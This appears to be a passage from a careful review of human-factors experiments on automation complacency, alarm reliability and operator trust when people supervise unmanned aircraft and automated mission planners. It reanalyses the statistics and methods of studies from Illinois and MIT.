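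False alarms had the clearest effect under high workload, when a fault occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target. Pilots with frequent false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, nearly as long as pilots who had no alarm took after a fault began. Their full response took about 18 seconds longer than with a perfect alarm. Looking at the gauges later accounts for 11.5 seconds of that, and they seem to have spent most of the rest checking that the fault was real.

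Pilots whose alarm often gave false alerts detected only 42% of the faults under high workload, compared with 92% for pilots with no alarm. The alarm missed only one fault in the whole mission, so Wickens and colleagues conclude that the pilots missed some true alerts. Many of these pilots seem to have trusted the alarm too little, although the 42% alone could be mistaken for a sign of complacency.

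The results for pilots whose alarm missed faults are harder to interpret. Under high workload, these pilots detected 58% of faults, also far below the group with no alarm. They may have become absorbed in inspecting a target and counted on the alarm to interrupt them, which would be complacency. But the eye-tracking shares cover only low workload, and the detection rates combine faults that triggered the alarm with faults that did not, so we can't tell how many of the alarm's misses these pilots caught.

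The figures are also rough. The shares of looking time add up to more than 100% in each group, and to as much as 111%. Judging from the published test statistics, most analyses used about 30 of the 39 pilots, seven or eight per group. The large differences in response time are still convincing, but the smaller differences in looking time and target detection are less certain.

### Evidence that the two effects overlap

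*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two further experiments with one simulated aircraft. They had 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. When the aids were unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer detection of system faults, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that reliance and compliance were "relatively independent of each other".

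The data only partly supported that conclusion. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes the same work as showing that misses affected only reliance, while false alarms appeared to affect both compliance and reliance. The measures of the other tasks had been too insensitive to establish that false alarms affected reliance. The eye-tracking experiment also suggested this effect, since pilots with frequent false alarms looked at the gauges twice as much as those with a perfect alarm. However, the first group's alarm had also missed a fault, so they had some reason to look.

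Dixon and colleagues removed that complication to make a better test. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They flew no simulated aircraft. The gauge went out of range in half of the trials, and an aid spoke a word when it detected this. After 20 practice trials, each participant completed 80 trials of 30 seconds. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the response had been correct.

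Eight participants had no aid, eight had a perfect one, and two more groups of eight had aids that were right on 60% of trials. One of those aids caught all 40 faults but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. Again, participants knew which error to expect. The experimenters later excluded one person from the group whose aid missed faults, for unusually poor tracking.

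Under the independence model, participants with the false-alarm-prone aid should have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alert, because it never missed a fault. Instead, their tracking suffered even before an alert. Their average error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and 131 or less for the groups with a perfect aid or no aid. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, but the false-alarm group tracked significantly worse than the perfect-aid group even in trials where the aid gave no alerts.

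Misses did not appear to reduce compliance. Participants responded to the miss-prone aid's alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds). With the false-alarm-prone aid, they took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm.

False alarms might reduce reliance for at least three reasons. Frequent alarms may disrupt tracking. False alarms may also be so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the device even when it is silent. Or people may check the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alarm more quickly. Dixon and colleagues doubt that this last strategy worked, because decisions were slower when false alarms were frequent.

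Looking ahead may still have been reasonable, even if it didn't make decisions faster. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the trial began. Participants could be fairly sure that an alarm was coming soon and that they would have to read the gauge to judge it. Their worse tracking in those first seconds might therefore reflect preparation for the alarm rather than distrust of the aid's silence. The trials without an alarm can't distinguish these explanations, because participants couldn't know in advance that no alarm would come. A test with alarms at longer and less predictable intervals would distinguish them better.

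The same experiment measured how often participants accepted each kind of error. They agreed with 35% of the false alarms, reporting a fault that did not exist. In the miss-prone group, participants failed to report the fault in only 5% of the trials where the aid missed one, which shows little complacency about missed faults. But those faults were unusually easy to catch. Participants had only one gauge to check, a fault stayed visible for at least 18 seconds, and the aid missed four faults out of five, so they could treat the task almost as if they had no aid.

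Some participants also used good automation too little. Those with the perfect aid could have answered every trial correctly by agreeing with it, but they disagreed with 4% of its alarms and 7% of its silences.

Other experiments show that the harm from false alarms depends on the task. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) gave participants an imperfect aid that searched for military targets alongside them. Dixon and colleagues describe a version with a perfectly reliable gauge alarm, in which false alarms from the target aid disrupted participants' other work at least as much as misses did.

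By contrast, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) presents evidence for a low alarm threshold. A system that gave four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task, while miss-prone systems appeared to harm performance. This is compatible with the cry-wolf effect, because people can benefit from an alarm that catches nearly everything and still respond more slowly than they would to a perfect one. But it counts against a general rule that false alarms are worse than misses. The better threshold depends on how quickly the operator can check an alarm and what happens if a fault goes unnoticed.

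An alarm can also indicate how likely a fault is, which might reduce the drawbacks of a low threshold. *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation* (Clark, Peyton and Bustamante, 2009) compared such alarms with ordinary on-off alarms in a simple uncrewed-aircraft simulation with 100 students. Participants made the most accurate decisions about releasing weapons with the likelihood alarms.

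Only one of these Illinois tests of imperfect aids clearly used several aircraft. Levinthal and Wickens first reported it in 2005 and published it again in 2006, comparing supervision of two aircraft with supervision of four. Dixon and colleagues report effects similar to those in the target-search experiment, where false alarms disrupted other work, but give no figures. The detailed evidence for the model therefore comes largely from people who supervised one aircraft or none. False alarms and missed failures could do more harm with several aircraft, because each aircraft has its own gauges to check and its own alarm to answer, but single-aircraft experiments cannot measure how much more.

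### Three automated displays at once

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on how people divide their attention among several automated displays. The researchers, from the US Naval Research Laboratory and several universities, used SCOUT, the Supervisory Control Operations User Testbed. Ninety-six participants monitored three displays under both low and high workload, with automation that was right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time.

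Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This ratio alone does not show that operators hardly ever catch a miss. It would be the same if participants overlooked 25% of misses and 10% of false alarms, or 90% of misses and 36% of false alarms.

That pattern is the reverse of the one in the student experiment with a single gauge, where participants accepted far more false alarms than misses. The difference in set-up is a plausible explanation. A false alarm draws attention to where the error is, whereas an operator finds a miss only by looking without a prompt. Participants with one gauge and constant misses learned to look all the time, but those with three displays had more places to watch, so an unprompted look was less likely to fall on the right display in time.

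Participants were worse at detecting automation failures under high workload, but their detection stayed mostly the same across the three levels of reliability. The eye-tracking data help explain why reliability made little difference. Participants spread their attention about equally over the displays, so they should catch roughly the same share of failures on each.

Equal attention may not be the best policy. If all three displays handle the same number of events, the least reliable one fails six times as often as the most reliable one, so an ideal operator would normally check it more. Under the Illinois team's account of visual attention, people also look more often where they expect events and where those events matter. Participants might not have learned which display was least reliable, or they might have decided that tracking three levels of reliability was not worth the effort.

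Foroughi and colleagues interpret the result as system-wide trust, meaning that people form one level of trust for the whole set of displays rather than a separate one for each. If so, participants misallocated their attention by checking the 70% display too little compared with the 95% one, but this would not show that they checked too little overall.

The flat detection rate also does not show that people would stay equally alert if the whole system became more reliable. Every participant saw the same mixture of displays. If participants based their trust on the system as a whole, the experiment varied the reliability of its parts but not the overall reliability that determined their trust. Testing the effect of overall reliability would require giving different groups systems with different average reliability. The result does agree with the 1993 complacency experiment, in which the level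 of constant reliability also made no significant difference.

### What the 70% crossover measures

In a 2007 synthesis of 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids, Wickens and Dixon found that an aid became worse than none, on average, when its reliability fell below about 70%.

To calculate the figure, they compared performance with an imperfect aid against performance without it, then fitted a straight line to the gain or loss as reliability changed. The crossover is the reliability at which the line reaches zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aid with 60% reliability lowers performance by 10 percentage points and one with 90% reliability raises it by 20. The line rises by one point for each percentage point of reliability, so it crosses zero at 70%.

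The 69% figure is a fitted average, so the point at which an aid becomes harmful can vary. In the eye-tracking experiment, pilots with the 60% alarms caught every fault under low workload and responded in just over 3 seconds, compared with about 7 seconds without an alarm. Under high workload, they did much worse than pilots with no alarm. In the student experiment, the miss-prone aid and the false-alarm-prone aid were both right on 60% of trials, but only the false-alarm-prone one made fault detection significantly worse than having no aid.

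Aids with the same reliability figure can perform very differently. In the student experiment, the miss-prone aid caught only 20% of faults but gave no false alarms. The false-alarm-prone aid caught every fault, but only 56% of its alarms were genuine. The eye-tracking experiment used a different measure of reliability, which compared the number of errors with the number of faults and left out the long periods when the alarm was correctly silent. An aid labelled 60% reliable in one experiment may therefore be much better than one with the same label in another.

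If people can do a task unaided, they could in principle ignore an aid that falls below the crossover and perform as well as they would without it. When they do worse, they must be either depending on it too much or losing time to its alarms. The average loss in performance doesn't distinguish between the two, so it can't be used to measure complacency.

Above the crossover, the figure is even less useful as a measure of complacency, because overall performance can improve when operators don't check the gauges at all. Suppose that people working without an alarm detect 800 of 1,000 faults. With an alarm that catches 950, an operator who answers every alarm and never otherwise looks at the gauges will detect 950. Overall detection rises from 80% to 95%, but the operator catches none of the 50 faults that the alarm missed. The calculation behind the crossover would count this as a clear benefit,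 even if one of those 50 faults destroyed an aircraft.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this trade-off to a tall tree, which falls harder than a short one. Automation that helps more while it works can do more harm when it fails. Knowing that an aid is well above 70% reliable is not enough to estimate that harm, which depends on how often operators catch the remaining failures and how much harm each missed failure does.

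## Wrong weapon releases by operators supervising four aircraft at MIT

In one version of MIT's strike simulation, the automation armed and fired weapons unless the operator stopped it, so if the operator did nothing, it could destroy a target that commanders had cancelled. This happened a few times, and Cummings and Mitchell took it as a sign of complacency. The evidence is thin, because the twelve participants made only eight wrong releases in total, including some by people who fired every weapon by hand.

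Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) describe the same experiment more fully in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. The experiment used a simulation called MAUVE, the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment.

### The four versions and the veto window

Three participants used each version of the scheduling aid. Each of the two sessions had 19 targets, but unexpected events, such as a new threat area or a failure that forced an aircraft to return to base, disrupted the plan seven times in one session and 13 times in the other. In the busier session, two or three of these events sometimes happened within a minute. The simulated aircraft also flew about four times faster than real ones, so a strike that would normally take hours lasted half an hour. The experiment therefore tested busy supervisors, who may miss things for different reasons than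 someone who has watched hours of uneventful flight.

| Version | Level | What the aid did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed times and the next expected action in a table | Participant |
| Passive | 2 | Showed the next 15 minutes on a coloured timeline | Participant |
| Active | 4 | Added predicted conflicts and advice on delays to the timeline | Participant |
| Super active | 6 | Showed the passive timeline and carried out the attacks | Automation, unless vetoed |

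At each target, a 10-second arming window came just before a 20-second firing window. Under management by exception, the super-active version, the participant had a separate veto box for each action, yellow for arming and red for firing. Each box named the target and counted down the seconds, from 30 at most. The participant could also stop an attack by removing the target from the aircraft's plan.

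Commanders cancelled targets with a red message in the chat window and an alert sound. The automation kept following the old plan until the participant intervened. It had not malfunctioned in these cases, so they tested whether participants noticed that the plan was out of date.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the Air Force's 2004 follow-up experiment, in which participants had a limited time to veto each action the automation announced, but consistently carried out the action themselves before the automation could. Shorter time limits raised their workload and made their performance worse.

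### Eight wrong releases

Participants wrongly destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busier session and one in the quieter session, a significant difference (p = .034). The level of automation made no significant difference (p = .878). Each participant nominally had three chances to make this error in the busier session and two in the quieter one, for a total of 15 in each group of three. The actual number varied because participants could make the error only after getting the right aircraft to the target.

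The counts for each level follow from the description and statistics that Mitchell and colleagues give. In the busier session, the manual group made the most wrong releases, and the passive and active groups tied for the fewest. Over all 24 sessions, the mean was 0.333 wrong releases per session and the standard deviation was 0.565. These figures imply that one session had two wrong releases, six had one, and the rest had none. Only one way of dividing these counts among the four groups fits all of this and gives the published p-value of .878.

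| Version | Wrong releases, busier session | Wrong releases, quieter session |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 3 | 0 |
| Passive | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Active | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Super active | 2 | 0 |

The one wrong release in the quieter session came from either the passive or the active group. Mitchell and colleagues also count 13 occasions on which the management-by-exception group correctly cancelled an attack. Adding two wrong releases gives exactly the nominal 15 opportunities, which supports the reconstruction.

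Two errors in 15 opportunities is a rate of 13%. Even if the opportunities were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 40%. The experiment could therefore have missed a large difference between the levels, and the lack of a significant result does not show that they were equally safe.

The passive group is the best comparison for the management-by-exception group because it had the same timeline but armed and fired by hand. The passive group made one or two wrong releases and the management-by-exception group, whose automation did the firing, made two, a difference of at most one error.

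### The case for complacency

Cummings and Mitchell argue that the management-by-exception group was content to let the computer arm and fire without checking each release against the updated orders. They support this with the group's scores for comprehension, one part of situation awareness, which were the highest in the study. They attribute the high scores to the group having fewer actions to perform and more time to watch the screens. If these participants understood the situation and still let cancelled attacks go ahead, they may have stopped checking the automation.

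The manual group is a serious problem for this argument, because its members made the most wrong releases even though they had no automatic firing to be complacent about. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these participants had fallen into a habitual pattern of scanning the displays, or that their workload was too high. They add that there was usually little time between a cancellation and the planned attack. This shortage of time could also have led operators supervising automatic firing to make wrong releases.

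In *Automation*, an earlier study of automation bias, participants met the same events on the same tasks, some with a decision aid and some without, so the researchers could attribute errors of omission to the presence of the aid. The equivalent comparison in MAUVE does not support that attribution, because the unaided group did no better than the aided group.

The comprehension scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. Cummings and Mitchell describe them as answers to questions in the chat window, but they appear to be ratings based on observation of the sessions. Mitchell and colleagues report that the team used the ratings instead because the answers disagreed with them. Their p-values for the ratings match those Cummings and Mitchell give for comprehension, including .084 for the difference between levels.

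The comprehension rating was based on how often an aircraft took repeated hits in a threat area without the participant intervening, and how long aircraft loitered at missed or cancelled targets. Neither measure shows whether the participant had read a cancellation message. The loitering measure also favored management by exception, because automation that fires on time leaves fewer missed targets to loiter at.

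Response times to the chat questions suggest another explanation. The manual and management-by-exception groups took longer to answer, on average, than the other two groups. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a sign that these operators had less spare mental capacity, which fits poorly with the idea of a relaxed supervisor with time to watch everything. Cancellations arrived in the same chat window, so the two groups that made more wrong releases in the busier session may just have been slower to deal with messages.

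The 13 successful cancellations are also evidence against general complacency. Participants used the veto box for only five of them. In most of the others they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as evidence that participants understood the problem and were not blindly clicking boxes. The researchers attribute the errors to participants' reluctance to interfere with firing, which they saw as the computer's job, whereas they saw re-planning as their own. That could explain the two cases in which an attack went ahead, but the same people had stopped the other 13.

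Complacency also depends on how serious the consequences of a missed error are. The scoring system deducted 45 points for destroying a cancelled target, the value of an average target. Judging by score alone, an operator had little reason to neglect several valid targets to guard against one wrong release. The instructions, however, ranked compliance with changed orders above destroying targets on time. In a real strike, hitting friendly forces or civilians would be far worse than missing a valid target.

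Two participants may still have stopped checking. To find out, the experimenters would need to know whether each had read the cancellation and whether they had looked at the veto box. The software recorded mouse clicks and messages, which can't show where someone was looking.

Cummings and Mitchell write in their discussion that the errors "may be a case of automation bias", but in their abstract and conclusion they state that operators exhibited evidence of it. They cite as precedent a 2004 conference paper by Cummings on automation bias in time-critical decision aids. In that line of work, which concerned retargeting Tomahawk missiles in flight, higher levels of automation did not necessarily improve the controller's performance. This makes automation bias a plausible risk in a strike mission, but it does not establish the cause of two errors in a different task, where the automation was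 carrying out an old order rather than offering advice.

Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable where a wrong action has severe consequences, as with weapons, and may suit reconnaissance better. This advice can be sound even if no operator was complacent, because a busy operator can also miss the chance to veto an action. But requiring a person to fire each weapon did not prevent wrong releases in this experiment, and the researchers did not test management by consent.

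### Why the recommending aid failed

The active version produced the lowest overall scores in the busier session. The published accounts differ on which versions it did significantly worse than. Cummings and Mitchell report all three others, while Mitchell and colleagues report only management by exception. In the quieter session, the versions did not differ significantly.

The team had expected the active version to help. It muted the colours around predicted conflicts to make them stand out. In the busier session, participants with this version requested an average of about 27 delays each, compared with 16 in the passive group and 5 in the manual group.

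Mitchell and colleagues give the formula for the chance that a request would succeed:

P = 1 − e^(−t/450)

Here t is the number of seconds left before the target's deadline. The chance was about 86% with 15 minutes left, 49% with 5 minutes and 12% with 1 minute. Participants did not know the formula, but they knew that early requests were more likely to succeed. According to the researchers, many kept asking until the last moment, probably because people tend to overestimate small chances.

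Repeated requests for a delay were more likely to succeed than a single late request, however. Each reply took 5 seconds, so a participant could make 12 requests in the last minute. If the requests were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 58%. The bigger drawback was that the participant spent a minute on one target while three other aircraft went unwatched. A successful delay could also make the same aircraft late for its later targets.

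The researchers think the highlighting made distant conflicts too prominent. Predictions for the next 5 minutes were much more reliable than those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead, but the display marked all predicted conflicts alike, and busy participants treated them as equally likely. They tried to perfect the whole schedule and lost track of what the aircraft were doing at that moment.

This differs from complacency about automatic firing, because the participants were working hard and attending closely to the aid. It may still have involved automation bias, if they followed the advice to delay a target without checking how the delay would affect the rest of the schedule. The number of requests is not enough to tell whether they did, because participants also requested delays on their own initiative when an aircraft was running late.

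Observers saw clearer examples of poor cross-checking in both the passive and the active groups. Many participants watched the timeline and rarely looked at the map. They flew aircraft through threat areas, and some tried to fire while the aircraft was at the wrong target because the timeline showed an open window. Mitchell and colleagues give no counts for this behaviour, but it fits the definition of automation bias at least as well as the wrong releases do. It appeared in the groups that made the fewest wrong releases in the busier session.

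Operators can also neglect an aircraft deliberately when they are overloaded. One participant in the busier session gave up on an aircraft and left it loitering for over seven minutes, so it missed its three remaining targets, but managed two of the others well. Another tried to manage all four, missed six targets and sent an aircraft through a threat area. Cummings and Mitchell judge the first strategy better. A simple measure of how often each operator checked each aircraft would make the first participant look more complacent.

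The poor result for the active version does not contradict the Air Force's finding in favour of management by consent, although Cummings and Mitchell compare the two. The active version only gave advice about the schedule. Participants still had to arm and fire by hand, with no option to approve an attack and have the system carry it out.

### The redesigned display

In *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee tried to correct the active version's faults by replacing the strong highlighting with a dashed outline and adding a small diagram called StarVis to each aircraft's timeline.

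The diagram was a plain grey rectangle when there were no problems ahead. Triangles extended from its left side for targets the aircraft would reach late and from its right side for conflicts with other aircraft. A triangle's position showed the priority of the targets, and its height showed how many were affected. Before requesting a delay, the participant could tick a box beside a target to see yellow triangles for the problems the delay would create.

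The team built two versions. In the local version, ticking a box showed the consequences for that aircraft alone, while in the quasi-global version it showed them for all four. The quasi-global version seems more useful in principle, because moving one attack can create a conflict with another aircraft.

Fifteen new participants each used the local version, the quasi-global version or only the timeline. The tasks and the two levels of workload were the same as before. Participants with the local version scored significantly higher than both other groups (p = .004), in both the quieter and busier sessions. The quasi-global version was no better than the plain timeline. Ratings of situation awareness followed the same pattern.

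Cummings and colleagues think the quasi-global version gave participants more information than they needed for the decision. Ticking one box could change all four diagrams, and participants had to inspect each diagram to judge the result. Participants using this version switched boxes on and off about 18 times on average, apparently to work out what had changed, compared with about 9 times for the local version.

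The size of the benefit is uncertain because about five people used each display. The measures concerned scheduling, and Cummings and colleagues do not report how many wrong releases occurred, so the results are evidence about directing attention but do not show whether the redesign reduces complacency.

The best performers requested few delays and concentrated on aircraft that were running late. This was sensible because a late arrival meant a certain miss, whereas a conflict meant only a busy period that the operator might manage. Participants who requested more delays tended to score lower (r = −.55), though this may be partly because some requested delays when they were already in trouble. Cummings and colleagues suggest removing conflicts from the diagram, or using an algorithm to detect them and alert the operator only to severe ones.

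## Accepting and rejecting an automated planner's proposals

The recommending aid in MAUVE could only advise an operator to delay an attack. In later experiments, the MIT laboratory used a planner that proposed a whole schedule for several vehicles, and the operator could accept, change or reject it. An operator who accepted a bad schedule without checking it could misdirect every vehicle at once. In the first of these experiments, though, most participants used the planner too little.

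### How the vehicles and the operator share the planning

Cummings, How and colleagues describe the simulation, OPS-USERS, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. One operator supervises an uncrewed boat and three uncrewed aircraft, one of which is armed. The vehicles search for moving targets, track the ones they find and destroy hostile ones once the operator approves the weapon launch. The operator decides which tasks the plan should include, and the vehicles divide those tasks among themselves.

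They do this with a decentralized algorithm. Each vehicle runs its own copy, and no central computer assigns tasks. The method works like an auction. Each vehicle's computer calculates how much a task would add to the score of that vehicle's plan and bids that amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tracking a target would add 8 points to one aircraft's plan and 5 to another's. The two exchange bids, the first gets the task, and the second chooses again from what remains. Bidding and comparing alternate until no two vehicles claim the same task, which takes less than a second with four vehicles and ten tasks. The vehicles can also swap tasks later without the operator, and they can carry out their plans even if they lose contact with the ground.

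A planner at the ground station runs the same algorithm to propose new schedules. When a proposal is ready, a button turns green, and pressing it opens a comparison screen. Three shapes there represent the current schedule, the proposed one and a working version that the operator can edit. The more colour a shape contains, the more area the vehicles will search and the more tasks they will complete. The operator can drag an unassigned task into the working version to see whether the planner can fit it in. If there is too little time or fuel, or more important tasks take priority, the task pops out again.

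The planner uses management by consent, so new tracking and attack tasks reach the vehicles only when the operator next approves a schedule. Ignoring the planner therefore delays those tasks.

### How a better score can hide a worse plan

The planner ranks schedules with an objective function, a formula that scores each one. Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that such a function typically includes only the variables its designers chose at the start, with fixed weights. A high-scoring schedule can therefore be wrong for the mission.

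Let S be the planner's score for a schedule and U the value of everything the score leaves out, so that the schedule's true value is S + U. The proposed schedule is worse than the current one when

U(current) − U(proposed) > S(proposed) − S(current)

The planner's score omits a loss that is larger than the gain it includes. Suppose the current schedule scores 100 and the proposed one scores 112, but the proposed schedule takes an aircraft away from a harbour where, according to a chat message, a target is hiding. If keeping the aircraft there is worth 20 points to the commander, the change loses 8 points overall.

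Nothing has malfunctioned in this example. The comparison screen would show the proposal as the better schedule because the shapes represent only the factors included in the planner's calculations. To catch the error, the operator has to remember the chat message. An operator showing automation bias would accept the more colourful shape without considering what it leaves out.

The planner can also perform poorly on factors its calculations include. It plans search paths only four waypoints ahead, because computing time grows exponentially with path length. A vehicle may therefore keep searching nearby while a large unsearched area lies beyond that limit. An operator who notices this on the map can create a search task in the distant area, which makes the vehicles reallocate their work.

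### How often the planner should interrupt

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how often the planner should ask the operator to consider a new schedule. According to Cummings, How and colleagues, who analysed data from the same experiment, 31 participants each completed three ten-minute sessions. A green button and a sound prompted them every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The planner could usually produce a better-scoring schedule every 10 seconds, so the experimenters held proposals back until the next prompt was due.

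Rapid replanning could raise workload, and it made the whole system perform worse. At the fastest rate, participants received about 20 prompts in a session, compared with five at the slowest. They had to divide their attention between these prompts, identifying targets and answering chat messages. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) add in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that about 35% of participants said the planner frustrated them.

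Only nine of the 31 participants, whom the researchers called "consenters", followed the instruction to evaluate the planner's schedules when prompted. The other 22 mostly ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time, and they performed significantly worse. Cummings, Clare and Hart found that operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

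The consenters looked at schedules when the planner prompted them to, but they changed about 30% of the ones it proposed. If we treat the prompt as an alarm, their compliance was high, but that is separate from how much they depended on the planner's advice. Their better performance is a reason to answer the prompts, but it isn't evidence that operators should accept more of the schedules.

The consenters played more video games than average, and none had military experience. Participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, and these attitudes were associated with poorer performance. Cummings, Clare and Hart see implications for selecting and training operators.

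That advice goes further than the evidence, because the experimenters didn't assign anyone to be a consenter. Participants who found the interface easy may have had more time to answer prompts and also scored better. In that case, persuading the others to answer more prompts would do little for their performance. The researchers identified the groups by statistical clustering after the sessions, and the successful group had only nine members.

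In a follow-up experiment, Clare, Maere and Cummings gave 29 operators a dial to set the interval between prompts, from 1 to 360 seconds. The operators could also turn the prompts off. Each operator completed three 15-minute sessions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

The operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions but tended to stay near the initial setting. In sessions that began with prompts every 30 seconds, the median final setting was still 30 seconds. With the dial, workload no longer differed significantly between the starting rates, but performance still did. Operators who started at 30 seconds found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time.

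The interruptions themselves may have caused that result, even when the operator didn't respond to them. Or the scenarios, which the researchers considered similar in difficulty, may not have been quite equal. Extra replanning does not easily explain the result, because the starting rate had no significant effect on how often, on average, operators opened the comparison screen.

### An operator who always agrees

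Cummings, How and colleagues also tried to measure how much the consenters' judgement added. They compared the nine consenters with one person who played a fully obedient operator for 27 sessions. This person opened every proposal when prompted, accepted it unchanged, usually within half a second, and never created a search task unprompted. A completely complacent operator would behave the same way, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how much complacency would harm performance on this mission.

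| Measure | Consenters compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every prompt rate |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Time that targets were tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference (p = .974) |

Human guidance helped with the search, where an operator could see neglected areas and send vehicles back to places worth checking again. It didn't help with tracking, which requires rapid calculations about several moving objects. The planner already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time. Attacks on hostile targets followed fixed rules, so the operator could do little to improve them after identifying a target and receiving permission to fire.

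The obedient operator covered more area when prompts were less frequent, because vehicles search when they have no other task and new tracking and attack tasks reached them less often. When prompts came every 120 seconds, the obedient operator covered about as much area as the consenters but still found fewer targets. This suggests that the consenters were better at choosing where to search and when to search there again.

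The paper's abstract reports an improvement in system performance of up to 50%, but that was the best result on one measure. The researchers used the number of targets found as a proxy for search quality, since the ultimate goal was to destroy targets. Yet the consenters found more targets without destroying significantly more hostile ones. A ten-minute session may have been too short for the extra finds to lead to more attacks, or the operators may have found some targets too late.

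The consenters were also the best performers out of 31 people, so an average operator would probably add less. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare's 2013 doctoral thesis at MIT, made a similar comparison using all 48 participants. They searched 63.0% of the area on average, 12% more than the 56.2% searched by an obedient operator, who accepted every schedule and otherwise left the search to the planner. In 16 of their 96 missions, participants searched less area than the obedient operator did.

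Rejecting bad schedules may not explain the whole gain either. Unlike the obedient operator, the consenters changed some proposals and could also create their own search tasks. The search tasks alone might account for the extra targets. To find out, the experimenters would need a third condition in which operators created search tasks but accepted every schedule.

### Raising and lowering trust

If operators intervene too little because they trust the planner too much, lowering their trust should improve the search. Clare, Cummings and Repenning tested this idea in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2015). Their experiment appears to be the one with 48 participants that Clare describes in more detail in his thesis.

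After a tutorial, one group of 16 read six favourable comments by earlier users, who called the planner fast, intuitive and smart. Another 16 read six complaints about its poor decisions and the lack of manual control. The remaining 16 read no comments. Psychologists call this advance influence priming. Everyone then flew a practice mission and two 20-minute test missions, and every two minutes they reported in a small window how much they trusted the planner.

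Favourable comments raised trust. Before the test missions, the group that had read them rated their trust 13.8% higher than the group with no comments and 20.7% higher than the group that had read complaints. The complaints did not significantly lower trust compared with reading nothing (p = .420). The differences in ratings persisted during the missions, but the groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire at the end. By then the participants had spent more than 40 minutes with the planner and could judge it from their own experience.

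Clare had used a computer model to predict that the group that read complaints would cover 68.6% of the area, the group that read nothing 62.7%, and the group that read praise 60.3%. In the experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in area covered, so lower trust did not produce the expected improvement for participants as a whole.

Reading complaints may have made mistaken strikes more likely. Participants made such strikes in 14 missions, either by destroying a friendly target or by attacking when the rules did not allow it. The group that had read complaints flew 11 of those missions, or 34% of its 32, compared with 5% of the other 64. Each person flew two missions, so as few as six people could account for the 11.

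The operator identified targets and approved launches, so these strikes were not cases of accepting a bad schedule. Clare thinks they most likely happened because participants who distrusted the planner had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood a rule. Those participants were slower to answer two of the five messages he used to measure spare attention, which offers some support for his explanation. If he is right, an operator who becomes warier of one part of a system may make more mistakes in another.

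### Frequent video-game players

The main finding of the 2015 article is that participants who often played video games appeared more likely to trust the automation too much. Among them, those primed towards lower trust achieved 10% better system performance than those primed towards higher trust. Clare, Cummings and Repenning suggest that such players may bring valuable skills but also be prone to automation bias.

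In the thesis, Clare classed 18 of the 48 participants as gamers because they played at least once a week. Five of them had read complaints and six had read praise, so the 10% figure apparently compares five people with six. One exceptional gamer could account for much of such a difference. On the main measure, area covered, the average was 63% and the best mission reached 85%. Replacing one average gamer with someone who reached 85% in both missions would raise a five-person average by more than 4 points, or about 7%.

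Clare also decided to examine gamers separately after seeing the results. He had noticed that frequent players operated the interface faster, and that gamers were unevenly divided between two other conditions. These were good reasons to examine them separately, but an effect found in a subgroup chosen after seeing the results needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

The evidence that gamers trusted the planner more is weak too. The correlation between how often people played and how much trust they reported was .216 (p = .037). That p-value is consistent with counting each participant's two missions as separate people. With 48 independent people, a correlation of that size would not be statistically significant. Gamers also created slightly fewer search tasks, but the result was marginal (p = .062). Gaming had almost no correlation with the area covered.

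Higher trust isn't necessarily excessive. If lowering gamers' trust improves their performance, that would be indirect evidence that they had been intervening too little. A direct test would count how many bad schedules gamers and others accepted. In the earlier experiment, however, people with gaming experience tended to cooperate more with the planner's prompts, and this cooperation was associated with better performance. Both findings could be true if gamers look at schedules when they should but accept too many of the bad ones.

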